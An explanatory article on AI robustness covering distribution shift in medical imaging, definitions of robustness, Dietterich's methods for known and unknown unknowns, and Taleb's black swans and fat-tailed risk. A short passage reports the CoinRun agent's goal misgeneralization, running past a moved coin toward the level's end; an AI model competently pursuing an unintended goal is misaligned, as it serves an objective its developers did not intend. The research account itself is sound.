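# Robustness of AI systems to distribution shift and black swan events

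## What do robustness, distribution shift and black swan mean?

In artificial intelligence, robustness is a system's ability to maintain acceptable performance and safety when conditions differ from those its developers built and tested it for. Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and the examples come from particular places and times. A distribution shift is a difference between the pattern of cases in those examples and the pattern the system meets in use. A black swan, a term popularised by the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, is an event of extreme impact that observers did not expect and explain only afterwards. Some distribution shifts, such as the one caused when a hospital buys a new scanner, are too ordinary to be black swans.

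### What a test score measures

To build a model that reads chest X-rays, developers collect images, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no finding". If x is an image and y is its correct answer, the distribution, P(x, y), is how often each kind of image occurs together with each answer. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. A model could achieve this by memorising, so developers hold some of the data back. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) describe the usual division into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to monitor progress, and a test set that is not used until training is over. They advise against returning to the test set during development, because this makes the scores unrealistic. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*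 (2022), requires that test data share no cases with the other two sets.

Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 test images right. Its benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of test cases that it gets right, is 90%. If the test images are a random draw, the statistical margin is about two percentage points either way, so accuracy on future images should lie somewhere near 88% to 92%. That inference needs one condition:

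P_train(x, y) = P_deploy(x, y)

Test results carry over to future cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the data the developers collected. A larger test set doesn't remove this condition. With 100,000 images from one hospital, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.2 points, but the developers would still not know how well the system works at the hospital across town. In *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift*, Kilim, Olar and colleagues (2022) call this condition an oversimplification and find it false for medical images, because human tissue, physicians' labels and machine settings all vary. Castro and colleagues point out that performance in use can be arbitrarily poor unless something is known about how the two distributions differ.

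The usual way of holding out test data tends to hide the problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, uses 80% of each X-ray collection for training and 10% each for validation and testing, and keeps all of a patient's images in one part. The model is therefore tested on new patients, but their images come from the same hospital's machines and are labelled in the same way, so the test is in-distribution. For an out-of-distribution test, the study also runs each model on three collections from elsewhere. *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?* (Pooch, Ballester and Barros, 2019) had already tried this with four large chest X-ray collections and found that changing the test collection drastically altered performance.

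### Types of distribution shift

A distribution over images and answers can be factored in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given an image, and P(x | y) is the probability of an image given an answer. Each standard type of shift is named after the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. If a model is used at a new hospital with older patients, for example, the mix of images changes, but the correct diagnosis for any given image stays the same. This is the mildest case. Castro and colleagues note that a correct predictor remains correct, provided the training data covered the full range of images that turn up later. A model too simple to fit that whole range may still perform worse, and developers can partly compensate by weighting each training image by P_deploy(x)/P_train(x). Switching to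 a new scanner is often called covariate shift too, but Castro and colleagues classify it separately as "acquisition shift", because the same body now produces a different image.

Label shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of each answer, while the appearance of each disease stays the same. A model might catch 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clear 90% of healthy patients. In a ward where half the patients have pneumonia, nine in ten of its alarms would be right, but in a screening programme where 5% have it, only about one in three would be. Accuracy is 90% in both places, so the screening staff could not detect the problem from accuracy alone. Prevalence does differ this much between real datasets. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases were malignant at the hospital where the model originated, 27 of 103 at a second site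 and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. Performance dropped between institutions, but patients' ages also differed, so label shift cannot explain the whole drop.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same image now has a different correct answer. This can happen with X-rays, even though a lung either is diseased or is not, because the "correct answer" in X-ray collections is a label. Software often extracts that label from a radiologist's report, and radiologists disagree. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) trained models on four of the largest public collections, more than 200,000 X-rays in total, and tested them on one another's data. The models performed well across collections at detecting an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They did worst on "infiltration", where results were inverted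 between two of the collections. Cohen and colleagues argue that a shift in the images alone would not produce such an uneven pattern.

That argument is suggestive at most, because a change of scanner might also obscure small findings more than a large heart. Their figures on relabelling are more direct evidence. Three readers of the same images failed to agree on "airspace opacity" in 10% of cases. When other teams relabelled images from the US National Institutes of Health for pneumonia, agreement with the original labels was as low as 10% on a scale where 100% is perfect. Cohen and colleagues conclude that retraining a model on a local hospital's data may only fit it to local labelling habits. Castro and colleagues also see no general remedy for concept shift other than having people relabel the data.

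In the remaining case, new categories appear after training. A chest X-ray model from 2018 had no output for Covid-19, so any answer it gave about a Covid patient was wrong or irrelevant. This is an extreme form of label shift, in which P_train(y) = 0 for a disease that later occurs. Reweighting cannot correct it because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Milder versions are common. For example, the public collections that Cohen and colleagues used have only partly overlapping label lists, so for many pairs of collections they could not score a model on a given disease.

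### Definitions of robustness

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on making AI systems act as people intend, defines robustness as resilience "when operating across diverse scenarios" or under adversarial pressure. For the diverse scenarios, it cites the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who has written on how a system can act well with an incomplete model of the world. It adds that a robust system should cope with black swans, citing Taleb, and with "long-tailed risks", citing the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Robustness to black swans is much harder to test than robustness to diverse scenarios, because developers can collect diverse scenarios and run tests on them, but nobody can write a test for a black swan in advance.

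Ji and colleagues also include a system's goals in their definition of robustness, which covers "the correctness of its objective in addition to capabilities". Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a coin. When researchers moved the coin from its usual place at the end of the level, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The agent could still run and jump as well as before, but its objective had not carried over, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Including goals in the definition matters much more for a system that takes many actions in a row than for a model that only labels X-rays, because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal may do more damage than one that breaks down.

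The ISO/IEC 22989 standard defines robustness as the ability of AI systems to maintain the level of performance their developers intended "under any circumstances", as quoted by Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*. The European Defence Agency uses the same definition. No system meets it if it is read literally. A model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays, for example, will fail on a black image or a photograph of a dog. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that the word has a definite meaning only once people have specified "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". For the X-ray model, a usable requirement might be that it still detects collapsed lungs, with performance falling by at most two points, when the images come from portable scanners.

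Schnitzer and colleagues reach the same view from engineering practice. They write that measuring a system's overall robustness is impractical, but measuring its resistance to specified conditions is feasible. For a driverless train's track detector, they list sensor noise, bad lighting, dust or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden track and geometric distortion. They concede that they can hardly show that the list is complete, so they also call for a search for unknown conditions that degrade performance.

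A robustness requirement becomes testable when someone names the conditions, but a black swan is by definition a condition that nobody named. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the AI risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, partly addresses this problem. It replaces "any circumstances" with "a variety of circumstances" and adds a requirement that the system perform in ways that minimise potential harm to people in an unexpected setting. An X-ray model could meet that added requirement by passing a strange image to a radiologist, even if it could not identify what the image showed.

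NIST thereby includes some of safety in robustness. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of AI systems that plan and use tools, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the two, defining safety as not causing harm and robustness as remaining reliable under non-ideal conditions. They consider robustness "often necessary but not sufficient for safety", because a system can be robustly competent at something its designers never intended. By the definition of Ji and colleagues, the CoinRun agent lacks robustness, since its objective did not survive the change. Qi and colleagues would class its behaviour as robust competence in pursuit of the wrong goal. Both descriptions fit the facts, so anyone who reads that a system is "robust" needs to know which definition the writer is using.

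### Accident and attack

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. Research on robustness makes a similar distinction. Natural robustness concerns changes that arise on their own, such as noise or fog. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that an attacker has altered, sometimes imperceptibly, to make an error as likely as possible. If a model fails on one image in a million, that image will rarely occur by chance, but an attacker can search for it and use it repeatedly. A measured rate of accidental failure therefore gives little assurance against attack. Not every system needs both kinds of protection to the same degree. Schnitzer and colleagues left attacks out of their train case because, according to the risk analysis, the likelihood of one was negligible.

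### Two meanings of "long tail"

The phrase "long-tailed risks" can refer to situations or to losses. Situations have a long tail when many kinds are each rare but together common. If there are 10,000 unusual kinds of chest X-ray, and each turns up once in 100,000 images, one image in ten is unusual. Losses are heavy-tailed when a few extreme events account for much of the total harm.

A system can face either one alone. The X-ray model meets a long tail of situations, but as long as its errors are independent, each harms one patient and none accounts for most of the total harm. A program that prices flood insurance for one valley sees much the same inputs every year, with few unusual cases, yet one flood in fifty years may cost more than the other forty-nine years together. More varied training data would help the X-ray model but do almost nothing for the insurer, who needs financial reserves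 instead.

Whether an event is a black swan depends on what the observer expected as well as on the event's size, so a flood that an insurer already has in its tables is not a black swan for that insurer. A black swan also does not require a distribution shift. Something that happens once in ten million X-rays will probably be missing from a collection of 200,000, and it can appear in a clinic without any change in the distribution.

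## What did Thomas Dietterich mean by robust AI?

Thomas Dietterich called a system "robust" if it can act well even though its model of the world contains errors and leaves things out. A model is whatever the system uses to represent its surroundings, such as a list of diseases with their probabilities or a map of a road. He gives the full account in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), the printed version of his 2016 address as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Oregon State University, where he is an emeritus professor, describes him as one of the founders of machine learning.

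The title echoes an essay by Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer who had recently died. Minsky had observed that almost any error paralyses a typical computer program, whereas a person whose first method fails will find another way. Horvitz (2008), an earlier president of the same association, had already proposed the goal of agents that prosper despite "inescapable incompleteness" in what they sense and represent, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*. Dietterich reviewed the methods researchers had for reaching that goal and grouped them into eight ideas.

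### Five things a system must withstand

By 2016, companies and governments were starting to use AI for driving, surgery, share trading, power grids and weapons, where a mistake can kill people or cause huge financial losses. Dietterich lists five things that such a system must withstand: errors by its human operators, misspecified goals, cyberattacks, errors in its model, and aspects of the world that the model leaves out. He includes operator error because a surgeon and a surgical robot, for example, act as a joint system. As an example of a misspecified goal, a self-driving car told to "Get to the airport as soon as possible" might break laws and injure pedestrians if it took the command literally.

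The address focuses on errors and omissions in the model. Known unknowns are uncertainties that the model represents, such as the probability a car's software assigns to a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Unknown unknowns are things the model does not represent at all. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) gives the example of the Onewheel, a one-wheeled electric board, as a new kind of object for automated cars. Dietterich was most interested in unknown unknowns because they would remain even if engineers solved the other four problems.

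He also used these terms to divide the history of AI. Until about 1984, researchers mostly worked on "known knowns", such as chess and theorem proving, where a program has all the facts and the only uncertainty comes from unfinished calculation. From about 1980, researchers working on problems like medical diagnosis began to use probabilities for facts that a program could not observe. Dietterich thought a third period, concerned with unknown unknowns, had just begun.

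The terms do not fit the list of five perfectly. An error that nobody suspects is hardly a "known" unknown, even if it concerns something the model represents. The methods for known unknowns can handle such an error only if the designers had allowed for errors of that kind and size.

Ji and colleagues cite this article for the phrase "diverse scenarios", but the wording is theirs, not Dietterich's. It keeps his demand that a system should work under many conditions but drops his distinction between errors and omissions. A team could test a car in 10,000 scenarios that all come from the same incomplete idea of what can happen on a road. Their definition includes cyberattack as adversarial pressure and, roughly, misspecified goals as the correctness of the system's objective. Operator error has no obvious place in it.

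Their separate mention of black swans comes closest to Dietterich's unmodelled aspects of the world. *Position* (2025), a paper on why catastrophic failures of complex AI systems are inevitable, makes this link more formally by defining a black swan as a large gap between a plan's value in an agent's model and its value in reality. That definition is wider than Dietterich's category, since a bad enough error in a modelled probability could also produce such a gap.

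If every robot in an army has the same flaw, all of them might attack the wrong targets. Dietterich therefore opposed deploying autonomous weapons until someone could give strong guarantees of robustness for the robots and their human commanders together, and he thought a treaty banning the weapons would be safer.

### Why no model is complete

Dietterich gives two reasons why engineers can't build a complete model. The first is that it is impossible, which AI researchers long ago described as two problems. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. To start, a car engine needs fuel, a charged battery, working parts and a tailpipe with no potato in it. The ramification problem is that nobody can list all the consequences of an action. Starting the engine moves the car, but in a closed garage it also fills the air with carbon monoxide.

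The second reason is that a complete model would take too much data to learn. He summarises the theory of machine learning in a rough formula:

error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

By this rule, a model ten times as complex needs ten times as much data to reach the same error rate. In his slides *Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Dietterich concluded that "we must deliberately oversimplify our models!" Designers would then leave some things out of a model on purpose, to keep errors down.

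Optimizing with an incomplete model tends to push a system toward the places where the model is wrong. Suppose a delivery firm's model has every stop taking 20 minutes, and drivers work shifts of 480 minutes. The best schedule has 24 stops and uses every minute. If stops really take 21 minutes, the driver cannot finish. A schedule of 15 stops would still fit in the shift even if each took 30 minutes. In Dietterich's terms, the optimum often lies on the boundary of the feasible region (the set of plans that are possible under the model), where the model is most likely to be incorrect.

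He contrasts this with biology. Evolution does not maximize a stated objective. The organisms alive today are those whose ancestors survived a series of threats. They carry spare copies of genes and alternative chemical pathways, individuals vary, and populations spread out so that one fire or drought does not kill them all. All of this has drawbacks in good times. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) applies the same argument to engineering, saying that designers who optimize for cost, weight and power end up near the edge of the feasible region, with a product that is robust to known hazards but fragile to new ones.

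### Known unknowns: optimizing against an adversary

The methods for known unknowns keep optimization but allow for mistakes in the model. In robust optimization, the planner imagines an adversary who changes the model's numbers within set limits to make the plan fail. If the adversary may add up to 20 minutes to every delivery stop, the only safe schedule has 12 stops, half the original number. Dietterich notes that this kind of protection often gives very poor solutions. Researchers therefore give the adversary a budget, B, which limits the total change:

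max over plans x of [ min over errors δ of J(x, δ) ], with δ₁ + δ₂ + … ≤ B

Here J is the value of the plan. With a budget of 80 minutes of delay per shift, the safe schedule has 20 stops, because 20 × 20 + 80 = 480. By solving the problem for several budgets, the firm can see how many deliveries it would give up for each degree of protection. It still has to decide how much delay is plausible.

Regularization discourages a learned model from memorising its training examples. Developers look for the model h that minimises

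Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ‖h‖

where L is the loss on each training example, ‖h‖ measures the model's complexity, and λ sets the price of complexity. With λ = 0 only the fit to the data counts, and as λ grows the model's coefficients shrink towards zero. Developers usually choose λ by trying values on validation data, so it can look like an arbitrary setting.

Dietterich reports a 2009 result by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor about the linear support vector machine, a model that separates two classes with a straight boundary. Regularizing this model with weight λ is equivalent to training it against an adversary who can move the training points by a total distance of λ. Moving a point changes the model's score by at most the distance moved times the size of the model's coefficients, ‖h‖. The adversary can therefore add at most λ‖h‖ to the total loss, which equals the regularization penalty. Regularization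 protects the model against small changes to familiar data, but it does not help with a disease that was missing from the training set.

Robust inference applies similar caution to conclusions. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, the probabilities have their own distributions. A credal network uses a set of distributions, so it might estimate a patient's chance of having a disease at 30% to 60%. If treatment is worthwhile above 20%, the doctor can treat without knowing the exact figure, but if the threshold is 50%, the doctor needs more information. Exact calculation with these networks is generally intractable. Adnan Darwiche and his collaborators developed a related method for choosing medical tests, which picks the test most likely to lead to a diagnosis that further tests would not change.

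### Conditional value at risk

The remaining method for known unknowns is to change what a planner maximises. Planners usually maximise expected total reward, the average over all possible outcomes. Dietterich points out that a plan for an endangered species might have a good expected reward even though the species dies out 25% of the time. A planner can instead maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over only the worst outcomes, which at a level of 20% means the worst fifth.

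The table below compares two invented plans for managing a fish population. Each has ten equally likely outcomes, and a higher return is better.

| Plan | Returns, from worst to best | Average | CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 | 8.0 | (0 + 2) / 2 = 1.0 |
| B | 4, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7.0 | (4 + 6) / 2 = 5.0 |

A planner who maximises the average chooses plan A, and one who maximises CVaR chooses plan B. In Dietterich's own illustration, one plan has an average return of 3.06 in the worst 10% of outcomes. The plan that maximises CVaR raises this to 3.94, but its returns in the good outcomes are significantly lower.

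CVaR expresses dislike of risk, but Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that it also protects against errors in the model. In Dietterich's version, an adversary multiplies the model's probabilities at each step to make the plan turn out as badly as possible. The new probabilities must still add up to one, and the product of the multipliers along any course of events cannot exceed a budget, η. The plan that does best against this adversary is the plan that maximises CVaR at level α = 1/η.

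The fish table is a single-step example. At a level of 20%, the budget is 5, so the adversary can raise the probability of any outcome from 10% to at most 50%. It does the most damage by giving 50% to each of the two worst outcomes and nothing to the other eight. The expected return of plan A is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is its CVaR. A manager who chooses by CVaR at this level is therefore prepared for a model that underestimates the chance of a bad outcome by up to a factor of five.

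The adversary can only multiply the model's probabilities, so it cannot introduce an outcome to which the model gives zero probability. CVaR can therefore help when the model includes disease but underestimates its probability. Increasing the budget makes no difference when a new parasite arrives and the model has no state for it.

### Unknown unknowns: detection, causes and portfolios

Planners cannot set a budget for changes they haven't thought of, so the methods for unknown unknowns are less unified and have fewer guarantees. One method is to detect that a model does not fit the situation before acting on its output. Dietterich's example is a vision system his research team built to identify stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies from American streams. Scientists count these insects to monitor the health of the water. The team trained the system on 100 specimens from each of 54 groups of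 insects, and it reached about 90% accuracy.

A net dragged through a stream also collects leaves, twigs, worms and other insects. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, according to Dietterich's 2024 lecture. The classifier had divided all possible images into 54 regions, one for each group, so it would always label a twig as an insect. The researchers tried rejecting images on which the classifier had low confidence. When they balanced the two kinds of error, the system rejected more than 20% of the insects it had learned and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects. The 90% accuracy did not reveal this problem because it was measured only on images of the 54 groups.

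The group then tried a separate anomaly detector, which scores how unusual each input is and passes it to the classifier only if the score is below a threshold. They tested the detector on a standard collection of letters, using A and B as the known classes and C to Z as novel ones. It did better than an established method, but it had to reject 50% of the As and Bs to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters. Rejecting that many might be acceptable if a person can check every rejected case, but it would remove most of the benefit of automation. Detection has since improved a great deal, though Dietterich still held in 2025 that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

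Dietterich's advice to oversimplify may lead developers to remove information that is irrelevant to a task but useful for recognising inputs that don't belong to it. According to his 2017 slides, his group initially used black-and-white images because its tests showed that colour was not needed to tell the known insects apart, but colour turned out to be very useful for detecting new ones.

Detection is easier for a system that can wait. It can compare its latest 500 inputs with the 500 before them and raise an alarm if the two groups differ. This can work for a stream survey, where a delay of a few hundred insects does little harm, but a car that encounters one strange object has no time to collect a sample.

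Another method is to build models of causes instead of correlations. Suppose pesticide kills stoneflies and most farms in one region use it. A model that predicts few stoneflies near farms will do well there and fail in a region of organic farms. A model based on the amount of pesticide in the water can work in both. Dietterich calls causal models more "transportable" for this reason, and cites work by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim on the exact conditions under which they carry over. The method still depends on having the right causal variables. If a new parasite starts killing stoneflies, a model containing only pesticide will predict too many of them.

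Portfolio methods follow Minsky's remark about having several ways to do something. Dietterich's main evidence is SATzilla, a program for satisfiability problems, which require finding true-or-false values that meet a long list of logical conditions. SATzilla first runs two solvers for a total of seven seconds, which solves roughly half the problems. If neither succeeds, it measures 48 features of the problem and uses a learned classifier to choose one of seven solvers for the remaining time. On a benchmark of 1,490 problems with a limit of 20 minutes each, SATzilla solved 92%, compared with 80% for the best single solver.

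This is good evidence that a mixture of methods can beat any one of them, but weaker evidence about unknown unknowns, because the developers had optimized SATzilla for this type of competition. Dietterich also points out that a satisfiability solver can detect when it has found a solution. An image classifier can't check its answers this way. Five classifiers trained on the same X-rays may all give the same wrong answer about a new disease, which would make their agreement misleading.

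He therefore wanted portfolios of knowledge as well as of algorithms. A system might recognise an arch by its shape and also by its effect, since a child pushing a toy car through an arch has to change hands. An unusual arch that failed one test might still pass the other. The image-captioning systems of the time lacked these multiple kinds of knowledge. One correctly described a cat sitting on a chair, but it chose the word "sitting" because people often use it in captions for pictures with cats and chairs.

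### Expanding the model, from knowledge bases to language models

The last of the eight ideas is to give systems more knowledge. Dietterich accepted that a model of everything is impossible, but thought that existing systems failed mainly because they had "a model of almost nothing". His examples were knowledge bases, which are large stores of explicit facts. Doug Lenat had spent decades building one called CYC to capture common sense, other researchers were extracting facts from the web automatically, and Google's search engine used a graph of millions of objects and the relationships between them. Dietterich warned that any added fact may be wrong, and that a program reasoning from it can reach other wrong conclusions. In web search, millions of daily queries helped people find and remove such errors.

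AI systems did become much more robust through broader knowledge, but most of that knowledge came from pretraining, in which developers train very large neural networks to predict the next word in enormous collections of text. Nobody enters the facts one at a time or can look one up and delete it. "Expand the model" was therefore the right aim, but the method was wrong. Dietterich's formula did allow for this outcome, since it permits a complex model as long as the training data grow too.

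Dietterich's discussion of portfolios came closer to how language models are now trained. He wanted computers to gain a many-sided understanding of the world by performing tasks, holding conversations and interacting with other agents, and he expected their knowledge to become more robust as the variety of tasks grew. Developers now train language models on a wide variety of tasks and conversations, although most of the models' knowledge still comes from existing text.

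Dietterich acknowledges the change in his 2024 lecture, where he distinguishes the "known universe", everything known to a system's designer, from the "modelled universe", everything the system can represent. In a narrow system like the insect classifier, the modelled universe covers only the task. In large language models and similar systems, he considers the two universes nearly identical, though he cautions that the learned knowledge may be unreliable. A Onewheel would still be new to such a system, but the system should have the features to tell the board apart from familiar objects.

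*What's Wrong with Large Language Models* (Dietterich, 2024) is about this reservation. Dietterich calls these models the first broadly knowledgeable AI systems, but argues that they are statistical models of knowledge bases rather than knowledge bases themselves. He illustrates this with a small table of four business executives, three of whom work in California and one in Oregon. If someone asks where Karen Lynch works, who is not in the table, a database returns "unknown", which shows the user that the information is missing. A statistical model of the table returns California with a probability of 75%, but the correct answer is Rhode Island.

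His remedy was a modular system that keeps language skill separate from factual knowledge. He wanted researchers to use language models to build a successor to NELL, a program that extracted facts from the web from 2010 to 2018, and to store the results in a form that people can update and trace to a source. Developers have mostly left the knowledge in the network instead, and connected the network to search engines, calculators and programs that check its output. Dietterich listed these additions in 2024 but regarded them as workarounds. One of them, an external program that checked plans and reported errors back to the model, greatly improved results on 50 planning problems that the model had previously failed.

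In *The Many Flavors of Artificial Intelligence & Understanding Large Language Models*, a September 2025 talk for a general audience, Dietterich called large language models a "giant improvement" on earlier language models but advised people never to trust their output on anything important without checking the sources. One of his reasons was what he calls popularity bias. In 2024 he had asked ChatGPT how many grazing animals lived in South America before Columbus, and it gave him the estimated number of people. He suspects it did so because the question about people is much more common. This is a single anecdote about an older model, and some of his other criticisms from 2024, such as poor planning and reasoning, have dated quickly. But it suggests how a system with broad knowledge can still fail on a rare question by answering a similar, more common one.

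Broader systems are also harder to test. A driverless car has an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work, and engineers can check those conditions for hazards. Dietterich observes that general-purpose AI has no such domain except in narrow applications. The insect group knew where its samples came from, so it could at least work out that they would contain twigs.

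## What separates a rare event from a black swan?

An event that seldom happens is rare regardless of who observes it, but it is a black swan only for people who had not taken it into account.

### Taleb's three criteria

Europeans believed that all swans were white until they reached Australia and saw black ones. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) uses the term "black swan" for an event with three attributes. The event is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. Its impact is extreme. Afterwards, people come up with explanations that make it seem predictable.

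A lottery jackpot at odds of one in 14 million is much rarer than a stock market crash, but it is not an outlier in Taleb's sense because the organisers knew the odds before they sold a ticket. His criterion about hindsight is a useful warning for accident investigators. They can often find the cause afterwards, but that does not show that the engineers could have found it beforehand.

Whether an event is an outlier depends on the observer. In a footnote to the *Prologue*, Taleb writes that the worst mistake in interpreting his idea is to look for an "objective Black Swan" that would be the same for everyone. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the attackers. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb's technical book, gives the example of a turkey's slaughter, which surprises the turkey but not the butcher. People can therefore sometimes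 get rid of a black swan by sharing what they know. If a supplier knows that its camera fails below −30°C and the carmaker does not, the supplier can tell the carmaker in one line of a data sheet.

Taleb uses "grey swan" for a very infrequent event that has large consequences but still fits the observer's statistics, such as the fifty-year flood in an insurer's tables. The economist John Kay equates black swans with unknown unknowns in *Coronavirus* (2020). In Dietterich's terms, then, a grey swan is a known unknown with a very small probability, and a black swan is something the model leaves out.

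### Was the 2020 pandemic a black swan?

*Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic is not a "black swan"* (2020) reports a television interview in which Taleb called the pandemic a "white swan". In his 2007 book, he had already given globalisation as a reason to expect a strange new virus to spread.

The pandemic's impact was extreme, but it meets the other two criteria poorly. McGillivray (2020), in *Coronavirus is significant, but is it a true black swan event?*, points out that infectious disease has killed more people than wars or natural disasters, and that health experts had often warned of another outbreak. Institutional Investor's *Stop Calling the Pandemic a Black Swan* quotes an earlier scientific warning that new SARS-like outbreaks from bats were highly likely, particularly in China. Mothership's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event* (2020) adds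 that Singapore had used its experience of SARS to prepare. Because of these warnings, the event looked predictable before it happened, not only in hindsight.

Taleb's writing is less consistent than his interview. The 2007 prologue lists epidemics among the things that follow "Black Swan dynamics". If there is no objective black swan, the pandemic could have been a white swan for a virologist and a black one for a restaurant owner who had never read a warning. His flat denial that the pandemic was a black swan makes sense only if the outlier criterion depends partly on the available evidence, not just on what a particular person expected.

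The distinction matters because people can use the term "black swan" as an excuse. McGillivray feared that those responsible for preparing would dismiss their failures and then fail to prepare for the next pandemic. The Week's *Is coronavirus really a black swan event?* makes the same complaint about governments. Critics can use Taleb's criteria to reject the excuse by asking whether anything in the past pointed to the event. But the term depends on the observer, so anyone can claim to have been surprised. A company that calls an AI accident a black swan should be able to produce a list of hazards written before the accident and explain what it did about outside warnings.

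Whether an event counts as a black swan also depends on how narrowly one describes it. Danco (2020), in *Black Swan Events*, thought the economic shutdown really was a black swan, and asked readers to send him the name of anyone who had foreseen it. Similarly, the developers of an X-ray model in 2018 could have expected a new lung disease to appear one day, but could not have predicted what it would look like in an image.

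### The mathematics of tails

Danco reports that one week's unemployment claims in the United States were a "30-sigma event" by the standards of the previous half-century. Sigma is the standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from their average. In a normal distribution (a bell curve), a value 30 standard deviations above the average has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁹⁷. Since claims did reach that level, it is sensible to conclude that the normal distribution was the wrong model. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* draws the same conclusion from a deviation of only six sigma, if the choice is between a normal distribution and a power law.

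In a power law, the probability of exceeding a value x is

P(X > x) = x^(−a), for x of 1 or more

The number a is the tail exponent, and extreme values are more likely when a is smaller. The table below compares a power law with a = 1.5 to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. Both have an average of 3.

| Value x | Chance of exceeding x, normal | Chance of exceeding x, power law |
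|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 19% |
| 5 | 16% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 3.2% |
| 20 | about 1 in 10¹⁷ | 1.1% |
| 100 | about 1 in 10⁵¹³ | 0.1% |

Values above 5 are less common under the power law than under the normal distribution, but values above 100 are realistic only under the power law. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* says that black swans are more consequential, not more frequent. This contradicts The Diplomat (2020), which says the point of Taleb's book is that such events are more frequent than people think.

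The book also compares height with wealth. An extreme total of height requires several unusual people, whereas an extreme total of wealth usually requires only one. If two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, each is most likely 2.05 metres tall, but if two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

This is why a sample average can mislead. Suppose the costs of a company's accidents follow the power law in the table, and its first 100 accidents cost 2.5 units each on average, or 250 in total. If the next one costs 1,000, four times the total of the first 100, the average jumps to 12.4. Accidents above x account for a share x^(1−a) of the total cost, so those above 100 units make up only 0.1% of cases but 10% of the long-run cost. A record of 100 accidents would contain none of them nine times out of ten.

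The problem gets much worse with smaller exponents. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, note that there is no finite average when a is 1 or below. Between 1 and 2 an average exists, but sample averages approach it extremely slowly. As a rule of thumb, they treat variables with exponents up to 2.5 as impossible to forecast in practice. For an exponent of about 1.13, they calculate that an average would need 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as one from 30 observations of a normal distribution. Taleb's book puts the figure at 10¹¹, which is still more accidents than any company will ever record.

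The worst case on record is not a reliable limit on future cases. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the example of an engineer who designs a flood barrier for the highest flood so far. That flood was higher than every earlier one, so a barrier designed the same way before it would have been too low.

Power laws can arise from quite ordinary variation when something grows by multiplying. Taleb and colleagues give the example of an epidemic whose size is X = e^r, where r is its total growth. If r follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, with rate λ, then

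P(X > x) = P(r > ln x) = e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ)

With λ = 1.5, this is exactly the power law in the table. Modest differences in growth become enormous differences in size.

It is harder to show that a particular hazard follows a power law. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics spanning 2,500 years and concluded that deaths are extremely heavy-tailed. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalysed the same data and found that distributions without such a tail could fit them equally well. The exact exponent is therefore in doubt, but assuming a thin tail is the riskier choice for a planner. Even knowing the correct exponent would not make it possible to predict when the next pandemic will come. According to Taleb and colleagues, the central misunderstanding of *The Black Swan* is the failure to see that an event can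 have well-known statistical properties and still be impossible to predict.

### Long tails in machine learning

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) brought these ideas into machine learning research. It calls for models that are resilient to "unusual situations, and Black Swan events" as well as to attackers. Its main example is the stop sign. A self-driving car should recognize a sign that is tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel, but ignore one that is printed on a shirt or the side of a bus, attached to an open gate or a raised toll-booth arm, or held upside down by a traffic officer. The paper noted that models trained on petabytes of driving data were still not robust to such cases.

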